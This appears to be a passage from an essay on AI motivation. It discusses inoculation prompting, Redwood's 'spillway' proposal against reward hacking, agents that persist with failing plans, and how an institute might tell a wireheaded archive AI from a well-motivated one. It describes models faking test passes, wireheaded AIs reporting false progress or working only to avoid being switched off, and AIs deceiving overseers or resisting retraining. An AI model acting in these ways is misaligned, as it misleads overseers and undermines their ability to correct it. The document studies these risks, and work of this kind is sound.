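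However, the models had still learned to misbehave. The misbehaviour returned when the researchers told them "You are evil". It also returned to some extent when they told them "You write insecure code", and even "You write secure code" had some effect. The training instruction had changed when the models misbehaved without removing the tendency. A developer who tested such a model only with ordinary prompts could easily conclude that its motives were fine.

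The other *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), subtitled *Instructing LLMs to misbehave at train-time improves test-time alignment*, sketches a mathematical explanation. It assumes that training pushes a trait to whatever level earns the most reward. In simplified form,

change made by training = most rewarded level − level the instruction already produces

Suppose a weather-log AI earns the most reward by inventing figures for 80% of unreadable pages. With ordinary instructions it starts at 10%, so training has to add 70 percentage points. With an instruction to invent figures, it might start at 75%, and training would add only 5. If the developers then removed the instruction, the AI might invent figures for not much more than 10% of the pages, depending on how much of the change made under one instruction carried over to another.

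On this account, an instruction protects a model better if it brings out more of the bad behaviour before training starts. Developers can check this cheaply, so they can compare many instructions before paying for a training run. But *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that these instructions often fail to bring out the behaviour at all, possibly because the models refuse harmful requests. The researchers tried ten rewordings of one instruction, and the most effective told the model to play "a villainous and wicked advisor". If a model ignores an instruction, the instruction can't explain the model's behaviour, and training may strengthen some other motive.

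The method has had mixed results against reward hacking. In a 2026 proposal from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation*, Anders and Alex review some of these results. They say the models in Anthropic's November 2025 study of reward hacking in production training, *Natural Emergent Misalignment From Reward Hacking*, became somewhat misaligned in other ways even when their training prompts permitted the hacks, and still hacked after training. They add that Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic probably trained with such prompts, still cheats on impossible tasks and sometimes on possible ones.

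The spread to other kinds of misbehaviour suggests that training changed something more general than a habit of using one trick, but the change could be a new aim, such as getting a high score, or a broader set of bad habits. The continued hacking is even harder to interpret, since either a habit or the aim of getting a high score can produce it.

### A harmless motive for scoring well

Anders and Alex propose giving the model a motive before reinforcement learning begins, so that training strengthens that motive when the model reward hacks. They call it a spillway motivation, after the channel that carries excess water safely past a dam. They suggest a desire to score well on the current task, by whatever scoring rule the developers state. That desire would be enough to motivate any reward hack, so training would be less likely to strengthen a desire for power or a willingness to deceive.

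The motive would also need to be easy to satisfy. After release, the developers would tell the model that it will get the maximum score whatever it does. The desire for a high score would then give it no reason to prefer one action to another, so its other motives would determine what it does.

An invented example shows how this might work. A model can't fix a program, so it can either fake a pass or admit that it failed. Suppose it ranks its options by

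10 × score + 1 × helpfulness

Suppose a model cares ten times as much about its score as about being helpful. Faking a pass gives a score of 1 and a helpfulness of 0, for a total of 10. Admitting failure gives a score of 0.3 and a helpfulness of 1, for a total of 4, so the model fakes the pass. If it is sure of a score of 1 either way, faking still totals 10 but admitting failure totals 11, so the model admits that it failed even though it still cares more about its score.

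This resembles the limited version of Edit C, which makes only the reflex's reward constant. The model also has to believe what the developers tell it about its score, and its motives have to stay the same during use. Anders and Alex want it to care only about its current task, so that it has no reason to plan for future scores or cooperate with other copies of itself.

They see another possible advantage in giving the model an honest explanation for its behaviour. Current models sometimes describe a reward hack as what the user wanted. If developers had told a model that it might want a high score, and that this was acceptable during training, the model would have less need to make up a better-sounding reason.

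#### Objections

The proposal depends on the model keeping some good motives throughout training, which Anders and Alex regard as a major uncertainty. If the weight on helpfulness in the example fell from 1 to 0, both options would total 10 once the score was certain, and the model would have no reason to admit failure. A desire for a high score can produce every response that training rewards, including responses meant to teach good values, so it could gradually displace the other motives. They hope that if a model associates the harmless motive with good ones, they will grow stronger together.

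A guaranteed score would also not stop a habit. A model that had learned to end a program early whenever a test looked hard might keep doing so without thinking about its score. The weather-log AI's lapses into shipwrecks are reflexes of this kind. Anders and Alex think a prominent desire for a high score would make such habits less likely to form, but they admit it could also lead the model to hack earlier and more often in training, which might create more of them.

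The motive might become tied to the model's abilities too. If a model had learned to check its work and retry hard problems to raise its score, it might stop doing both once the score was certain. Developers could restore the effort by giving better work a higher score, but that would bring back the reason to cheat. A model with one clear aim may also be better at scheming than one with a collection of habits, because it can plan for situations it hasn't met.

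Anders and Alex published the proposal while they were still running experiments, so they have not yet shown that it changes motives or behaviour. A proper test would need to compare how often a model hacks when it is certain of its score and when it isn't, rather than just count hacks. If it hacked less when certain, that would be evidence that a desire for a high score had been driving the hacking. If it hacked equally often in both cases, it would more likely be acting from habit or disbelieving the promise.

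### How this differs from self-editing

In self-editing, a drive changes after the agent judges that it should, whereas in the cases above it changes after an action. Someone chooses a poster and then likes it more, or a model is rewarded for an act and whatever motive led to the act grows stronger. The agent doesn't compare possible changes beforehand or use its present goal to reject any of them. Herd and colleagues would count most such changes as motivation drift.

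Reward therefore can't replace the planner's judgement. If a faulty grading program had given the AI full marks for an essay on shipwrecks, training would have strengthened its interest in shipwrecks, however low its planner ranked them. A realistic agent that foresaw the update would have rejected it, but training doesn't require the agent's approval.

With a spillway motivation, the developers, not the model, plan the change. They decide which motive they would prefer training to strengthen and judge the result by their own goals. The model might judge it differently. Anders and Alex worry that a model that understood the scheme and knew it was in training would be more likely to resist the developers' wider efforts to change it.

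The AI's approval after the change wouldn't count for much either. Suppose training had gradually made the weather-log AI fond of copying for its own sake, and the institute then asked whether it was content with its motives. It might sincerely say yes, as Frankfurt's willing addict would. But the training that produced the fondness could also have produced the approval, so the institute couldn't tell from the answer whether the AI would have agreed to the change beforehand.

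## How a perfectly motivated agent would behave

The institute can learn little from the weather-log AI's approval of its own motives, so it would have to judge the AI by what it does. If the argument's fourth premise is right and nothing in the AI resists its work any longer, the AI should work more steadily than before. Whether it also works better depends on how the resistance affected its work.

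### What steady effort gains

In an earlier example, the AI spent a fifth of its time on shipwrecks. At that rate, an archive that needs 139 days of copying takes about 174, so removing the distraction saves about 35 days. A perfectly motivated AI would copy the last log as fast as the first, whereas a human clerk would slow down, take holidays and perhaps resign. Sotala had this advantage in mind when he wrote about minds that don't tire of their work.

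The AI would also save the effort of keeping itself on task. People use deadlines, supervisors and promises to friends for this, with mixed success. The AI would not need a program that blacks out the names of ships, and the institute could stop checking on it every afternoon.

Perfect motivation helps most with long plans. An agent with a 1% chance of abandoning a plan at each step will finish a 10-step plan about 90% of the time but a 100-step plan only about 37% of the time.

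### Fatigue as a sign that something else is worth more

Kurzban, Duckworth and colleagues (2013), in *An opportunity cost model of subjective effort and task performance*, proposed an alternative to the older explanation that mental fatigue comes from using up a physical resource, such as glucose. Some mental processes, especially those people use for planning and self-control, can serve only a few tasks at once. Using them for one task therefore has an opportunity cost, the value of their next best use. On this account, the feeling of effort is how people experience the brain's comparison of costs and benefits, and it pushes them to put less of their mind into the current task.

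*Feeling the force*, a study of mental effort over a simulated working day, illustrates the model with daydreaming, which is always available and immediately pleasant. A hard memory task feels more effortful than an easy one partly because it leaves less room for daydreaming. If the pay for the task is fixed, the task also becomes less worthwhile the longer it goes on.

Psychologists still disagree about this. *An Integrative Model of Effortful Control* lists four possible limits on effort: energy, opportunity cost, how much the brain can process at once, and a gradual weakening of the processing units during long use. *When do we experience effort?* (2026) rejects the view that effort is a signal of costs. If fatigue only marks a falling supply of energy, the weather-log AI could delete it and lose nothing while on mains power. But the AI's computing time is also limited, so it has opportunity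 costs whether or not anything in it registers them.

Suppose the archive work has a shortcut after all. After 50,000 logs, the AI could spend 20 hours studying the observers' abbreviations and then copy 75 logs an hour instead of 60. The remaining 150,000 logs would take 2,020 hours, including the study time, instead of 2,500. A weary clerk who wants an excuse to do something else may well find this method. The AI would save those 480 hours only if its planner regularly checked for better ways to do the job.

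Impatience can be useful in a similar way. *High monetary reward rates and caloric rewards decrease temporal persistence* describes someone who waits 15 minutes for a bus and then takes a taxi they could have taken at the start. The wait gave them evidence that the bus might not come, so the switch is not as inconsistent as it looks. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a bus will come, at a random moment within 20 minutes, and a 10% chance that it never will. After 15 minutes without a bus, the chance that one is still coming is 69%, and after 19 minutes it is 31%. An agent with no impatience would have to do this calculation or risk waiting indefinitely.

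### Boredom and exploration

In *On the Function of Boredom*, Bench and Lench (2013) propose that boredom arises when people's emotional response to a goal fades, and that it prompts them to look for another goal. Boredom differs from apathy, in which people are dissatisfied but don't look for anything better. It can lead to unwise choices, such as gambling or staring at a road accident. Bench and Lench admit that the evidence is thin, citing a search that found only 12 articles reporting experiments on the effects of boredom, compared with 510 on happiness, sadness, anxiety and anger.

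Some later work supports them. *Experienced entropy drives choice behavior in a boring decision-making task* (2022) reports experiments in which people chose repeatedly between two options, one of which came with more monotonous sights or sounds. People came to avoid the more monotonous option, and this tendency correlated with how bored they said they were. In *The temporal dynamics of opportunity costs*, Daw, Agrawal and colleagues (2022) extend the cost account to boredom as well as fatigue, treating both as the conscious experience of the brain's record of what else it could be doing.

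Researchers have also built something like boredom into machines. In *Temporal Abstractions-Augmented Temporally Contrastive Learning* (2022), a learning agent explored simple mazes and received more reward for reaching places that were far away on its internal map. A "boredom" term shrank the explored area on that map, which increased the distance to unexplored places and so the reward for reaching them. When the researchers removed the term, the agent explored one corridor of a T-shaped maze and ignored the other. In a maze of four rooms, it stopped after the second. *Boredom-driven curious learning by Homeo-Heterostatic Value Gradients* (2018) reports that agents with a form of boredom consistently learned better models of their world than other curious agents.

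Neither agent needs to feel anything for this to work. The boredom term is part of what the agent maximises, so another term or an explicit search plan might have the same effect. But an agent that removed the term without replacing it would explore less.

### Judging a plan hopeless and carrying on

Language models can already judge that an approach is failing and still not change course. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) studied AI agents that answer questions by calling tools, including sources that repeatedly return nothing useful. The agents often recognised that a source was useless but queried it again. Agents told they had eight actions typically answered at the eighth. When the researchers doubled the limit, the agents typically answered at the sixteenth, after about twice as many calls to the failing source, but they were no more successful. Telling agents that they could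 stop without evidence made them stop indiscriminately.

A separate judge doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *Good Judgment, Bad Advice* (2026), a second model judged whether an agent working on a computer task was making progress, needed more information, was repeating a failing approach or should give up. Steering agents with these judgements raised their costs without improving their success.

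These agents haven't edited their motives, and people with ordinary boredom also persist with hopeless plans. The experiments show that an agent needs more than a correct assessment of its plan. Through boredom and fatigue, people notice that work is no longer worthwhile and find it harder to continue. An AI that deleted boredom and fatigue would have to replace both effects, for example with a rule that forced its planner to reconsider after every thousand logs.

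### More effort of lower quality

People sometimes use drugs to make dull work attractive. The review *The Dark Side of "Smart Drugs"* (2025) cites research by Volkow and colleagues in which methylphenidate (Ritalin) made students more interested in monotonous tasks such as mathematical exercises. In *Not so smart?* (2023), Bowman, Coghill and colleagues tested how such drugs affect people's work on a hard problem.

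Forty healthy adults aged 18 to 35 took part in the experiment. They attended four sessions at least a week apart and took one capsule per session, receiving methylphenidate, dextroamphetamine (the main ingredient of Adderall), modafinil and a placebo in varying order. Neither they nor the experimenters knew which capsule was which. After taking each capsule, they attempted eight knapsack problems twice each, with up to four minutes per attempt.

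In a knapsack problem, each item has a weight and a value, and the goal is to find the most valuable set that stays within a weight limit. The obvious rule of starting with the item that has the most value for its weight can fail badly. Suppose the limit is 10, one item weighs 6 and is worth 9, and two others weigh 5 and are worth 7 each. Following the rule means taking the first item, which leaves no room for either of the others, so the total is 9. Taking the other two instead gives a total of 14.

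On methylphenidate and dextroamphetamine, participants worked longer and made about six or seven more moves per attempt, where a move puts an item in the knapsack or takes one out. On methylphenidate, they spent almost as much time on the easiest problems as on the hardest ones with the placebo. Modafinil's effects on time and moves were not statistically significant. But with all three drugs, each move added less value on average. The final knapsacks were also worth slightly less, though the chance of finding the best solution, about one in two, didn't change significantly.

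Participants whose moves were more productive than average on the placebo tended to be less productive than average on a drug, and vice versa. The first full knapsack people tried had fewer items in common with the best one when they had taken a drug, which is one clue to the cause. Bowman and colleagues conclude that the drugs increased motivation but made people less systematic.

The experiment is a loose guide to self-editing. These drugs affect much more in the brain than motivation, so the extra motivation may not have caused the worse moves. A four-minute puzzle is also very different from months of copying. An AI might be able to change its motivation without affecting anything else. Still, someone who measured only the time spent and the number of moves would have concluded that the drugs worked. The institute should therefore check how many logs the AI copies correctly, not just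 how many hours it works.

### Replacing curiosity with a calculation

If drives carry information, a capable AI might get the same information another way. In *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI can investigate things without enjoying discovery. It can estimate the value of information, which is how much better it expects to do if it finds something out before acting.

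Suppose the AI notices that one observer's rainfall figures look low. There is a 2% chance that he recorded inches instead of millimetres, in which case the AI will have to spend 83 hours correcting his logs later. Checking now would take half an hour and prevent that. The expected saving is 0.02 × 83, or about 1.7 hours, so the AI should check. If the chance were 0.5%, the expected saving would be about 0.4 hours, and the AI should carry on copying. An AI with a strong attraction to oddities would check either way.

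One objection is that some discoveries are valuable for reasons nobody could have estimated. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of a person who investigates an odd patch of dirt for no particular reason and finds buried treasure. They reply that a mind could learn from past cases that such investigations are sometimes worthwhile, and adopt a policy for when to investigate. It might always investigate a strange squawk from the bathroom but look at discoloured ground only when doing so took little effort. They illustrate the exploration–exploitation trade-off, which serves the purpose of boredom, with an AI that wants tasty cheesecake. It might use up a whole galaxy trying every plausible recipe, then make the best one forever.

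Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that human curiosity is especially good at leading people to useful knowledge. Students often find the mathematics of lightning dull, although it is far more useful than stories about Thor. So even an AI that began with a drive towards curiosity might replace it with a calculation that wasted less time. They think this is the most likely outcome for a superintelligence, but not certain, since an AI might come to value some of its strategies for their own sake, as people did.

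The argument requires the AI to value curiosity as a means, since a realistic agent that valued discovery for its own sake might keep the drive however inefficient it was. The AI also has to calculate at the right moments whether an anomaly is worth checking. Curiosity draws attention to odd figures whenever they appear, but a planner that has stopped looking for them may never consider whether to check them. The AI could reserve a small share of its time for anomalies, though it would also have to estimate how large that share should be.

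Even if the calculation worked perfectly, Yudkowsky and Soares think something would be lost. People value discovery for its own sake as well as for what it brings. In *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, they write that an AI that gave up its curiosity in this way would move further from "an interesting and flourishing future". This is a judgement about what makes a future good, and someone who cared only about the rainfall archive would have no reason to share it. An AI could also quickly remove any human-like values its developers had managed to give it, if it decided on reflection that it would rather have others.

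### Peer's passion for table legs

Greg Egan's Peer, the software mind with the warehouse of table legs, is free of boredom, procrastination and burnout, and each occupation absorbs him completely while it lasts. An essay in the magazine Reactor describes him as someone who "persistently rewrites who he is". Before his exoself gave him a passion for woodwork, he was devoted to higher mathematics and proved new results in group theory. Before that, he wrote more than 300 comic operas.

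His enthusiasm is therefore no guide to what is worth doing. It was as strong for table legs as for mathematics, and would have been as strong for counting sand. If someone asked why he was carving another leg, he could only say that he wanted to. The weather-log AI could say that the archive will help people study past storms, and that reason would still hold if the AI lost its enthusiasm.

A defender of Peer might answer that enjoyment is itself a good reason, and that he set up the exoself to keep an endless life from becoming tedious. This gives him a reason to have some passion or other, and gives other people a reason to leave him alone. It doesn't give him a reason to carve table legs in particular, because the exoself could have attached the same enjoyment to anything.

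*Attempting Immortality* (Farnell, 2000), a study of the novel, opens with a passage on the question of where self-transformation ends and death begins. An institute that let its AI acquire new tastes for every job would face a more practical version of that question. It would want the AI to keep its standards of accuracy through each change, so that if it loved rainfall in March and tax records in June, it would be careful with both.

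### Discipline in the service of good and bad goals

Whether an AI should have perfect motivation also depends on what it is motivated to do. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a serial killer who becomes more intelligent and disciplined won't necessarily become kinder, and will probably become more dangerous. The 100-step plan that a distractible agent finishes 37% of the time could be to digitise an archive or to deceive the institute, and removing the lapses makes either plan more likely to succeed.

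An honest AI that loses its place can usually start the page again, so its lapses mostly waste time. But an AI that abandons a deception halfway may leave evidence behind, so a weak will could allow the institute to catch it. Someone unsure of an AI's goals might therefore prefer it to remain a little distractible, although this would be a very unreliable safeguard.

But boredom could also be a hazard. In a 2020 opinion piece for Scientific American, the philosopher Andreas Elpidorou warned that an advanced AI in confinement might need entertainment as well as guards, since a bored AI could behave in unpredictable and harmful ways. He doesn't claim that machines will be bored. In *Won't it realize that its goals are boring?*, Yudkowsky and Soares expect that by default an AI won't be, or at least not by the things that bore people. If Elpidorou is right about the danger, an AI with good goals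 would be safer without boredom, because it would keep checking a reactor's gauges even after thousands of uneventful nights.

None of this helps an observer find out which goals an AI has. An AI that cared about the reactor and one waiting for a chance to misuse it could both check the gauges carefully for years.

### Telling three agents apart

Suppose the institute has three AIs. The first used to stop for shipwrecks but has edited out that drive, the second is wireheaded, and the third never had a drive that conflicted with its plans. The third resembles Stockfish, Yudkowsky and Soares's example of a chess program that plays better than any human without needing to look forward to winning. The table lists some observations that would help tell the three apart, assuming the first and third both want an accurate archive.

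| Observation | Edited its drives | Wireheaded | Never had conflicting drives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff compare the progress report with the pages | They match | The report may claim far more | They match |
| The AI finds a private way to record the archive as finished | Ignores it | Uses it, unless its signal is already at the maximum | Ignores it |
| The institute cancels the archive and assigns a set of maps | Starts on the maps, but may drift back to rainfall until it edits itself again | Does the maps only if that protects its signal | Starts on the maps |
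| A new kind of distraction appears, such as a plague | May stop to read about it | Ignores it unless it affects the signal | Stops only if its planner judges that worthwhile |
| Engineers run a copy from before any edit or tampering | Stops for shipwrecks again | May work normally until it finds a way to reach its signal | Works as before |

The wireheaded AI is the easiest to identify if it has stopped working. It is harder to identify if it still copies logs so that the institute won't switch it off. A test would then have to give it a chance to record a false finish that looks private and safe, and a capable AI might suspect the test.

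The first and third AIs would behave alike on an ordinary day, so the institute would have to change the job or the distractions to tell them apart. An AI that resisted shipwrecks but stopped for every plague would not be perfectly motivated, because its edit removed only one distraction. Its planner could remove the next one, but only after detecting the lost time.

As Armstrong and Mindermann's proof implies, even these tests depend on assumptions about how the AIs work. An AI that ignored the false finish might want an accurate archive, or it might just have a habit of leaving such records alone. The old copy would be especially useful because the institute could compare the same AI before and after the change. If the copy stopped at the first shipwreck while the current version kept working, the institute would know that something had removed the distraction. To find out whether the AI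 had done it deliberately, staff would need a record of the edit and of the AI's reasons for it.
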